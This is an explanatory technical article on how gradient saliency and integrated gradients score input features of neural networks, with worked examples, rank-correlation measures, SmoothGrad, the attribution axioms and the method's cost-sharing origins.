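# Integrated gradients and gradient saliency: how they differ and when they rank features the same way

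## Scoring and ranking the inputs to a prediction

Gradient saliency and integrated gradients (IG) both score the input features behind a neural network's prediction. Engineers use the scores to find which pixels of a photograph, or which entries on a loan application, mattered most to a particular prediction. Both methods use the slope of the network's output, which is how steeply the output changes as one feature changes. Gradient saliency scores each feature by the size of the slope at the actual input. IG averages the slope along a straight line from a chosen reference input, the baseline, to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values. The two methods must rank the features in the same order for some combinations of network, input and baseline, but for others the rankings have little in common.

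### The network as a function

A trained network is a fixed function that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns one or more numbers. The features are pixel intensities for a photograph, and might be income and savings for a loan application. A word is represented by a short list of numbers called its embedding. F(x) denotes the single output under study.

Networks build this function out of simple units arranged in layers. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes each unit as multiplying its inputs by weights, summing the products, adding a constant (the bias) and applying a nonlinear function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of one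 such unit might be F(x₁, x₂) = max(2x₁ − x₂ − 1, 0), with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. At the input (3, 1) its output is 4. At (0, 1) the sum inside is −2, so the output is 0.

The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes and every other feature stays fixed. For the one-unit network at (3, 1), it is 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. At (0, 1) it is zero for both, because a small change in either feature leaves the sum negative. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives, and software computes it in one backward pass through the network, even for a colour image with 150,000 numbers.

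A classification network computes one score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over all classes. Logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the second logit drops to −1, the probability of the first class rises to 0.95 although its own logit has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits to generate images typical of a class because probabilities depend on the other classes in this way, and it computed saliency from the same scores. A recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), also takes F to be a logit. But *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defined IG for an output between 0 and 1, which in its image examples was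 the softmax probability. A comparison of the two methods therefore has to use the same output for both, or part of the difference will come from the softmax.

### From scores to a ranking

A feature attribution is a list of scores that measure how much each feature mattered to one prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues define it as a vector whose i-th entry is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to a baseline input. The scores describe the model, and conclusions about the world require further assumptions. Sarpong and Commey point out that gradient-based attributions support causal claims only under assumptions about where the data came from, which researchers rarely state.

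People mostly read attributions as rankings. Simonyan and colleagues aimed to "rank the pixels" of an image by their influence on the class score, and practitioners seem to use attributions in much the same way. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms who used attribution methods in their daily work. Twenty-one said the set of top features was the most critical information in an explanation, and they typically looked at the first five to ten. Eighteen paid close attention to the order of the top features, and 16 compared particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. All but one said the raw scores of different methods are not directly comparable.

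The sample is small and comes from two industries, but the interviewees' point about comparability applies to gradient saliency and IG because the two kinds of score have different units. If F is a logit and the feature is income in dollars, saliency is in logits per dollar and IG is in logits. A saliency score of 0.8 therefore can't be called larger than an IG score of 0.6, but both methods rank the features, and those rankings can be compared.

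Ranking features discards the sizes of their scores. In integrated gradients, the scores sum to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this valuable when someone uses the output as a quantity, as in a model that sets insurance premiums, and less so when only the top label matters.

### The two formulas

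For feature i of an input x, with baseline x′, the scores are:

Gradient saliency: |∂F/∂xᵢ (x)|

Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient, meaning the mean of the partial derivative along that line. The factor in front of it, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the feature's displacement from the baseline.

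Apart from the absolute value, the formulas differ in two ways. IG multiplies by the displacement, and it uses an average gradient instead of the gradient at the input. Either change can be made without the other, so there are four possible scores.

| | Gradient at the input | Average gradient from baseline to input |
|---|---|---|
| Without displacement | Gradient saliency (absolute value) | Average gradient |
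| Times displacement | Gradient × displacement | Integrated gradients |

IG differs from gradient saliency in two ways, since it averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input and multiplies the result by the displacement. Either difference, or both, can make the two methods disagree. When the baseline is zero, the displacement equals the feature value, so gradient × displacement becomes gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues regard the multiplication as a change in what the score measures. They call a score without it local, because it describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, and a score with it global, because it describes a feature's effect on the output relative to the baseline.

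Sarpong and Commey work through an IG example that shows both changes. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and let the input be (1, 1). The partial derivative is x₂ for x₁ and x₁ for x₂, so gradient saliency gives each feature 1. With the baseline (0, 0), both derivatives rise steadily from 0 to 1 along the path and average ½. Each displacement is 1, so IG gives each feature ½, which halves the scores but keeps the tie. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, the first feature has no displacement and receives 0, while the second has an average gradient of 1 and a displacement of 1, and receives 1. Gradient saliency still scores the features equally. Both IG results are correct, since the first accounts for the change from F(0, 0) to F(1, 1) and the second for the change from F(1, 0) to F(1, 1).

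### Where the methods came from

Gradient saliency came before IG. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2010) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at the data point, and applied it to iris flowers, handwritten digits and the toxicity of chemical compounds. It noted that this gradient is zero wherever the probability is flat. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a deep image network trained on 1.2 million photographs, using the logit as the output and the absolute value of each derivative as the score. Dissatisfaction with such maps led to IG. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) found that the output of a large image network had usually flattened out well before an image reached full brightness, so it also took gradients at dimmed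 copies of the image and added them up along the path from black to the full image. A year later, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the same three researchers justified the method with a set of axioms and gave the straight-line formula above. They also noted that economists had long used the same formula to share the cost of a project among its users, and that it was named after Aumann and Shapley, who published it in 1974.

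### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Gradient saliency scores have no sign, but IG scores do, and a large negative score marks a feature that lowered the output. Comparing the two rankings therefore requires a decision about how to treat signs. Researchers usually order features by absolute score, as Krishna and colleagues do for lists of top features. A signed comparison needs the raw gradient instead of saliency, and even then the signs mean different things. A positive derivative means that raising the feature would raise the output, whereas a positive IG score means that the feature's change from the baseline raised the output, and that change may have been a decrease.

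Ranking scores by absolute size instead of keeping their signs can change the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and correlated the new IG scores with the original ones. When they ranked scores by absolute size, the rankings stayed similar even after several blocks of layers had become random. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. They argue that the input, which enters IG through the displacement, largely determines which scores are big, while the weights determine the signs.

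After that comes the choice of measure. Suppose that a lender's network assesses an application, that F is the logit for approval, and that the two methods return these made-up scores:

| Feature | Gradient saliency | Rank | Integrated gradients | Rank by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.80 | 1 | +0.9 | 2 |
| Savings | 0.50 | 2 | +1.2 | 1 |
| Years at address | 0.30 | 3 | +0.2 | 4 |
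| Late payments | 0.10 | 4 | −0.6 | 3 |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of features at a time. Four features make six pairs, and a pair is concordant if both rankings put the same feature ahead. Here the rankings order income and savings differently, and also years at address and late payments, but they agree on the other four pairs. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant ones, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0. Krishna and colleagues also report the share of pairs on which two methods agree, which here is 4/6, or 0.67. Without ties this share always equals (tau + 1)/2, so a share of 0.5 is no better than chance.

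Spearman's rho uses the difference d between each feature's two ranks. For n features with no ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). The two ranks differ by one place for each of the four features in the table, so Σd² = 4 and rho = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

Top-k overlap ignores features ranked below k-th place. Both methods rank income and savings in the top two, so the overlap at k = 2 is complete. At k = 3 they share two of three features, or 0.67. Some researchers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists, giving 2/4, or 0.5. Neither version shows that the two methods rank income and savings in opposite order. For this reason, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a 2026 paper on how attributions vary between runs, adds rank-biased overlap, which compares the lists at every depth and gives the most weight to the top.

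The same two lists score 0.33, 0.6 or 1 depending on the measure, so scores from studies that used different measures tell us little when compared. Mixing signed and absolute rankings also distorts the score. If someone ranks IG by signed value and leaves the saliency ranking unchanged, late payments drops to last place in the IG ranking, five of the six pairs agree, and tau doubles from 0.33 to 0.67.

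An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and if most of the pixels hardly matter, tau and rho will mainly reflect the order of the unimportant ones. A top-k measure avoids this, but Krishna and colleagues thought the top k of individual pixels had little meaning, so they used rank correlation over all pixels instead. *MCIR* (2026), which introduces another attribution method, uses tau-b for the whole ranking and the Jaccard index for the top features. Tau-b corrects for ties, which are common with IG because every feature exactly at its baseline value scores zero. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) puts features with nearly equal scores in one bucket, so that a trivial gap does not count as a difference in rank.

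In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues scored the words "the shareholders claimed more" for a language model that predicted "than" as the next word with probability 0.53. The IG scores are 0.66 for "more", 0.19 for "claimed", −0.18 for "the" and −0.14 for "shareholders". The gradients are tiny, and the largest in absolute size is for "claimed", followed by "shareholders", "more" and "the". Ranked by absolute size, the two methods agree on the order of three pairs of words and disagree on three, so tau is 0. It is also 0 if the scores are ranked with their signs. The researchers picked this sentence to illustrate the advantage of their method, so it doesn't show how often the rankings disagree this much.

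## What gradient saliency measures

Software computes gradient saliency with one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. A network with two hidden units is enough to follow the steps:

h₁ = max(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1, 0)

h₂ = max(3x₁ − x₂ − 5.1, 0)

F = 2h₁ + h₂

At the input (2, 1), the forward pass gives h₁ = 5. The sum inside the second unit is −0.1, so h₂ = 0 and F = 10. The backward pass starts from F, which has a slope of 2 with respect to h₁. Since h₁ has slopes of 1 and 2 with respect to x₁ and x₂, the route through h₁ contributes 2 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and 2 × 2 = 4 for x₂. The second unit is off and stays off under a tiny change, so its route adds nothing. The derivatives are therefore 2 and 4, and saliency ranks x₂ first. In a large network, the backward pass does this for every route at once, multiplying the slopes along each route and adding up the results.

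The backward pass starts from one chosen output, because each of a classifier's logits has its own gradient. Simonyan and colleagues chose the highest-scoring class and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. The output can also be a difference between two scores. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) covers a contrastive version that takes the gradient of one candidate word's score minus another's, such as "has" minus "have". A context word that raises both scores equally then gets a saliency of zero.

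In a two-class model with a single logit, gradient saliency ranks features the same way whether it uses the logit or the probability p, because the gradient of p is the logit's gradient times p(1 − p), which is the same for every feature. With a softmax over several classes, the gradient of a class's probability also depends on the other logits' gradients, so the ranking can change.

### From several derivatives to one score

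A colour pixel has three derivatives, one for each colour channel, and a word has one for each dimension of its embedding, often several hundred. Ranking pixels or words requires reducing each set to a single number. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative, while in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* Sundararajan and colleagues added the three absolute values.

Taking the maximum absolute derivative across a pixel's color channels can rank pixels differently from taking the sum. Suppose pixel A has absolute derivatives of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for red, green and blue, and pixel B has 0.5 for each. A ranks first by the maximum (0.9 to 0.5), but B ranks first by the sum (1.5 to 1.1).

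Researchers who work on text have more options. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, list earlier studies that used the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the plain mean, and the dot product of the gradient with the word's embedding. Here are two words with made-up, two-dimensional embeddings:

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Dot product |
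|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | (0.6, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.6) | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| film | (0.3, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Both norms rank "terrible" first. The mean and the dot product rank it last, because its positive and negative entries cancel. The dot product also includes the embedding, so it is gradient × input summed over dimensions. Bastings and colleagues show the same kind of reversal in a trained BERT model that classified the sentiment of a film review. The token "eastwood" scored highest in the sentence by the L2 norm and lowest by the dot product, with IG in between. Researchers still use both kinds of score. *GBC* (2026), which applies gradients to systems of cooperating agents, offers the L1 norm and the product with the input as alternatives.

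Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much the reduction matters across a dataset. They gave models that classify whether one sentence follows from another the same sentences in English and four other languages, then checked whether matching words received similar scores. For gradient × input, the average Spearman correlation was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the L2 norm. For saliency, the two figures were almost identical, at 0.568 and 0.566. Saliency takes absolute values before averaging, so its mean is the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions, and positive and negative values cannot cancel. Because the test compares scores across languages, two reductions could do equally well on it and still rank some words differently.

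### What a small change would do

The first-order Taylor expansion gives saliency its meaning. For a small change δ in the input,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x) × δᵢ

If only feature i changes, by a small amount ε, the output changes by about ε times its derivative with respect to that feature. The feature with the highest saliency therefore changes the output most for a given small step. In the two-unit network, raising x₂ by 0.01 raises F by 0.04, and raising x₁ by the same amount raises F by 0.02. These figures are exact because a ReLU network is linear until a unit switches on or off, and here the second unit switches on only after x₁ has risen by a little over 0.03.

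Gradient saliency compares the effects of equal steps in each feature, so it depends on the features' units. If a lender records income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars and adjusts the network's weights to match, every prediction stays the same, but the saliency of income becomes 1,000 times larger. The choice of units can therefore determine how features rank in a loan application, though it rarely matters for images because pixel intensities share a scale.

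The expansion also shows what the different reductions measure. If only one colour channel of a pixel may change, by up to ε, the largest effect on the output is ε times the maximum absolute derivative. If all three channels may each change by up to ε, it is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. If the limit applies to the straight-line distance that a colour or an embedding moves, it is ε times the L2 norm. Each of these scores therefore ranks pixels or words by the largest effect a small change could have, but they differ in which changes they allow. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding gives the rate at which the output changes as the whole embedding is scaled up. It measures change in only that direction, which may not be the one with the largest effect.

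This makes saliency well suited to questions about perturbing an input. Ancona and colleagues give the example of adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an input that cause a large change in the output. If an attacker can change every pixel value by at most ε, the best attack, to first order, moves each value by ε in whichever direction helps, and each value's share of the effect is proportional to its saliency.

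A feature's saliency can differ from how much it contributed to the output. Suppose an applicant has no savings and the approval logit rises steeply with savings. Savings ranks high by saliency, which is useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change. But relative to a baseline of zero savings, savings contributed nothing to this prediction. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguishes the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", which saliency answers, from "what makes this image a car?"

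Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017) illustrate this in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* with a photograph that a network correctly classified as a rooster. Yellow flowers cover part of the bird, and the saliency map highlights them. The researchers think this is because changing those pixels to restore the hidden part of the rooster would probably raise the score, although flowers are no evidence of a rooster. This explanation seems plausible, but painting in the missing part of a bird is a large change, and the gradient only describes the effect of small ones.

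### What the absolute value discards

Because saliency discards the derivative's sign, a lender can't tell from a high saliency score for late payments whether more of them would raise or lower the model's output. Ancona and colleagues left saliency out of their experiments because the absolute value hides whether a feature is evidence for or against a class.

Samek and colleagues show this loss with a newsgroup post that a network classified as medical. Words such as "sickness" and "discomfort" supported the classification, while "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" pointed to the newsgroup about space. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output's value among the features layer by layer, separated the two groups of words, but saliency did not. Restoring the signs wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a derivative's sign doesn't show whether the word's presence supported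 the classification.

Discarding the sign of the gradient may improve saliency maps for photographs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper suggests this is because the sign depends on the object's surroundings. For example, a ball has negative gradients when it is dark on a bright background and positive gradients when it is white on a dark one. Handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are always white on black, so a positive gradient there does indicate support for the class.

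Taking absolute values before adding channels carries some risk. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) studied related methods that combine the channels of a hidden layer, and found that this order can highlight prominent objects unrelated to the chosen output. It did not test saliency on the input pixels, where there are only three channels to combine.

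### Why saliency maps look noisy

A saliency map of a photograph usually has bright specks scattered over both the object and the background. Samek and colleagues, for example, found high scores in the empty sky of a picture of a volcano. A network doesn't always need these pixels to classify the image. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out regions beside and above a camera in a photograph, where many high-gradient pixels lay, the class probability rose slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997.

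Smilkov and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. They took one image, added noise too faint for a person to see, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along the line between the two versions. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the pixel's red, green and blue derivatives changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

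ReLU units make such jumps possible. In the two-unit network, moving the input from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) switches on the second unit. The output rises only from 10 to 10.4, but the derivative for x₁ jumps from 2 to 5 and the derivative for x₂ drops from 4 to 3, so saliency now ranks x₁ first. A deep network has many units that can switch this way, and there is no particular reason for training to make the slopes vary smoothly.

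SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages:

(1/n) Σₖ ∇F(x + ηₖ), with each ηₖ drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ

For the two-unit network at (2, 1), Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 switches on the second unit in about 38% of copies. The average derivatives are about 3.1 and 3.6. They keep the original order but are much closer together, and they change gradually instead of jumping as the input moves. With enough copies, the average equals the gradient of a blurred version of F, which averages F over nearby noisy inputs. SmoothGrad therefore measures the effect of a small change in the input on this blurred function.

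Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change in the maps when they averaged more than 50 noisy copies. Noise of that size is easily visible, so the average covers a much wider neighbourhood than the imperceptible step that exposed the fluctuations. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings, with 5–20% noise and about 50 copies, and explains the fluctuations the same way.

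The evidence that SmoothGrad produces clearer maps is stronger than the evidence that it ranks features better. Its inventors looked through 200 random images and judged its maps more coherent than those of plain gradients or IG, meaning that more of the highlighting fell on the object. People may prefer such maps for reasons unrelated to what the network uses. The inventors conjecture that fluctuating gradients cause the specks, but say the noise might instead sharpen the maps by affecting some textures more than others.

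Versions of SmoothGrad also differ in what they average. The formula above averages signed derivatives, so a derivative that is +3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half averages to 0. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) instead computes the L2 norm of each word's gradient in every noisy copy and averages the norms. The same derivatives would then average to 3, and the feature could rank near the top.

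### Formal properties

Saliency depends only on the function the network computes. Two networks with the same output for every input have the same gradient wherever it exists, even if their weights and layers differ. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance. They argue that attributions should have this property because training can arrive at different weights for the same function. Layer-wise relevance propagation lacks it.

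A small exception arises in practice because most software sets the slope of a ReLU at exactly zero to 0. The functions x and max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) are identical, but at x = 0 such software returns a gradient of 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

Saliency is also zero for any feature that the function never uses, since changing that feature never changes the output. A feature that affects the output elsewhere can still have zero saliency at an input where the function is flat.

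The raw gradient is linear, so the gradient of a sum of two networks is the sum of their gradients. Taking the absolute value removes this property. If a feature has a slope of 2 in one network and −2 in another, its saliency is 2 in each but 0 in the summed network.

Saliency also lacks completeness. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), the scores of 2 and 4 sum to 6, but the output is 10, which is 8 more than the output at (0, 0). Between those two points the network is 2x₁ + 4x₂ + 2, so each feature accounts for exactly 4 of the increase. Rescaling the saliency scores to sum to 8 would instead give 2.67 and 5.33.

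## How integrated gradients accumulates slope along a path

Gradient saliency describes the effect of one small step away from the input. Integrated gradients (IG) instead starts at the baseline and follows the straight line to the input in many small steps. On each step, feature i moves by a small fraction of its displacement, which changes the output by about that movement times the partial derivative at that point. Adding up these changes for feature i alone, and letting the steps shrink towards zero, gives its score as a path integral:

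IGᵢ = ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dxᵢ, along the line from x′ to x

On a straight line, xᵢ changes at a constant rate as α runs from 0 to 1, so dxᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dα. The displacement xᵢ − x′ᵢ is constant and comes out of the integral, so the attribution equals the displacement times the average gradient along the path.

For F = x₁²x₂ with input (1, 2) and baseline (0, 0), the path passes through the points (α, 2α) as α goes from 0 to 1. On this path, the partial derivative for x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 4α², and the one for x₂ is x₁² = α². At the input, where α = 1, the gradient is (4, 1). The average of α² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average gradient is (4/3, 1/3). Multiplying by the displacements, 1 and 2, gives IG scores of 4/3 and 2/3.

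The integrated gradients scores sum to 2, which equals F(1, 2) − F(0, 0). Gradient × displacement gives 4 and 2, which sum to 6, because it applies the steepest slopes on the path to the whole distance. All three methods rank x₁ first.

### Why the scores add up

Completeness holds for any baseline and any sufficiently smooth function. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output a fraction α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). All the features move at once as α grows. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

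g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the IG scores, so the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). In the example, g(α) = 2α³ and g′(α) = 6α², of which x₁ contributes 4α² and x₂ 2α².

ReLU networks have kinks, so the proof of completeness needs some care. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed a function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable at almost every point. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero at almost every point, so integrating the slope gives 0. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness under two conditions that suit common networks. The output must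 never change by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves, and F must be differentiable at almost every point on the path.

A path can violate the condition on differentiability by running along a kink. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG is undefined there, but software still returns scores. Suppose the software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. If a network computes the maximum as max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, the scores are 0 and 1. If it computes the maximum as max(x₂ − x₁, 0) + x₁, they are 1 and 0. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that approximates it, gives each feature ½ in both versions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023; journal version 2025) states that this smoothing makes no difference in the limit on paths that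 don't run along a kink.

### Approximating the integral

For a trained network, software replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps, compute the gradient at the end of each step, and average:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

This is a right-endpoint sum. A midpoint sum takes the gradient halfway through each step, so (k − ½)/m replaces k/m. With four steps, the two sums give these results for x₁²x₂:

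| | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum | Gap from completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-endpoint sum | 1.875 | 0.9375 | 2.8125 | +0.8125 |
| Midpoint sum | 1.3125 | 0.656 | 1.969 | −0.031 |
| Exact integral | 1.333 | 0.667 | 2 | 0 |

The derivatives rise throughout this path, so each step is steepest at its end and the right-endpoint sum is 41% too high. The midpoint sum is 1.6% too low. The right-endpoint sum needs 31 steps to come within 5% of the correct total, and the midpoint sum needs three.

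The gap between the summed scores and F(x) − F(x′) reveals numerical error even when the exact scores are unknown, because F(x) − F(x′) takes only two forward passes to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the gap every time and adding steps if it is too large. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because the network was highly nonlinear. Each step needs its own gradient, so IG with 300 steps takes roughly 300 times as much computation as gradient saliency.

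Singhi and Kumari (2024) write in *Strengthening Interpretability* that many studies don't explain their choice of step count. They reran several versions of IG on image networks with 8 to 128 steps and found that IDGI, which modifies each step of the sum, was more sensitive to the step count than IG.

In a ReLU network, the gradient changes along the path only where a unit switches on or off, so the error comes from the steps that contain a switch. In the two-unit network from the discussion of saliency, F = 2 max(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1, 0) + max(3x₁ − x₂ − 5.1, 0), the second unit is on for only the last 4% of the path from a zero baseline to the input (2.1, 1). A four-step midpoint sum has no midpoint in that stretch, so it gives 8.2 instead of 8.4, missing the 0.2 that the second unit adds. A right-endpoint sum counts the unit as on for the whole last quarter of the path and gives 9.5.

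A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because errors in different features can cancel. For F = x₁² + 2.2x₂ − x₂², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the exact scores are 1 and 1.2. A right-endpoint sum with four steps gives 1.25 and 0.95, which add up to the correct total of 2.2 but rank the features in the wrong order. This error passes the completeness check, but rerunning IG with enough extra steps would change the ranking and reveal it.

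### The origin in cost sharing

The IG formula comes from a cost-sharing problem in which xᵢ is the quantity that user i demands and F(x) is the cost of meeting every demand. The Aumann–Shapley method scales all the demands up from zero in proportion and charges each user, per unit, the average marginal cost of their demand along the way. If the cost function were x₁²x₂, with user 1 demanding one unit and user 2 demanding two, user 1 would pay 4/3 and user 2 would pay 1/3 per unit. Completeness ensures that the payments add up to the total cost.

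The underlying theory appeared in Aumann and Shapley's *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, a book about games with a continuous population of players instead of a finite list. Other economists then looked for sets of axioms that only this method satisfies, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite several such results, including three from 1982 and one from 1985. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved a more general theorem about every cost-sharing method that satisfies a short list of axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues later used it to justify IG.

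### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they didn't trust experiments to settle which attribution method is best. If blacking out the top-ranked pixels barely changes a prediction, the attribution method may be at fault, but so may the network, or the unnatural image that the blacking out produced. Besides completeness, they stated five axioms, all of which IG satisfies when its path avoids running along a kink:

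| Axiom | What it requires | Why IG satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero. | The other features have no displacement, so this one receives the whole difference. |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that the function never uses scores zero. | Its partial derivative is zero everywhere. |
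| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function give the same scores. | The scores depend only on the function's gradients. |
| Linearity | The scores for aF + bG are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G. | Differentiation and integration are both linear. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they score the same. | The two features stay equal along a straight line, and so do their derivatives. |

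Gradient saliency satisfies all of these except linearity and Sensitivity (a). Sarpong and Commey cite raw saliency as a method that satisfies Sensitivity (a). This appears to be a mistake, since saliency gives a feature zero when the function is flat at the input, no matter how much the feature changed the output along the path from the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues also say that completeness implies Sensitivity (a). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) corrects this. Completeness only fixes the sum of the attributions, so a method could satisfy it while attributing the difference in output to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. IG can't do this because it multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's change from the baseline, which is zero if the feature didn't change.

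### Other paths and Shapley values

The proof of completeness works for any reasonably smooth path from the baseline to the input. If γ(α) is the point reached at α, the score for feature i is

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α) dα

where γᵢ′ is the rate at which feature i moves. Attribution methods of this form are called path methods, and IG is the one with a straight path. Every path gives scores with the same total, but the shares can be very different. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 2) with a zero baseline:

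| Path | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Move x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| Move x₂ first, then x₁ | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the two one-at-a-time paths | 1 | 1 |

When the features move one at a time, the first to move scores zero because the other is still at zero and the output can't change. The average in the last row is the Shapley value, another measure from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature switches from its baseline value to its input value, averaged over every order in which the features could switch.

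Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain why IG and Shapley values divide such products differently. With a zero baseline, IG divides a product of powers among its features in proportion to their exponents, so x₁ receives two thirds of the output of x₁²x₂. Shapley values split the product equally among its features, whatever the exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the output and the Shapley value gives it half.

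IG does not always seem to divide credit more fairly than the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. On the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller feature, so it has a slope of 1 and receives the whole output of 1, while x₂ receives nothing. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output would stay at zero if either feature did. They thought it was somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other. Their practical objection to Shapley values is the amount of computation, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and adding them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 calls to the network.

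### Do the axioms lead only to IG?

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, Sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Both claims are false as stated.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" based its claim about path methods on Friedman's theorem. But Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that the theorem assumes a cost that never falls when demand rises, and charges that are never negative. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, so an attribution method has to allow negative scores. When negative scores are allowed, the four axioms no longer exclude paths that double back.

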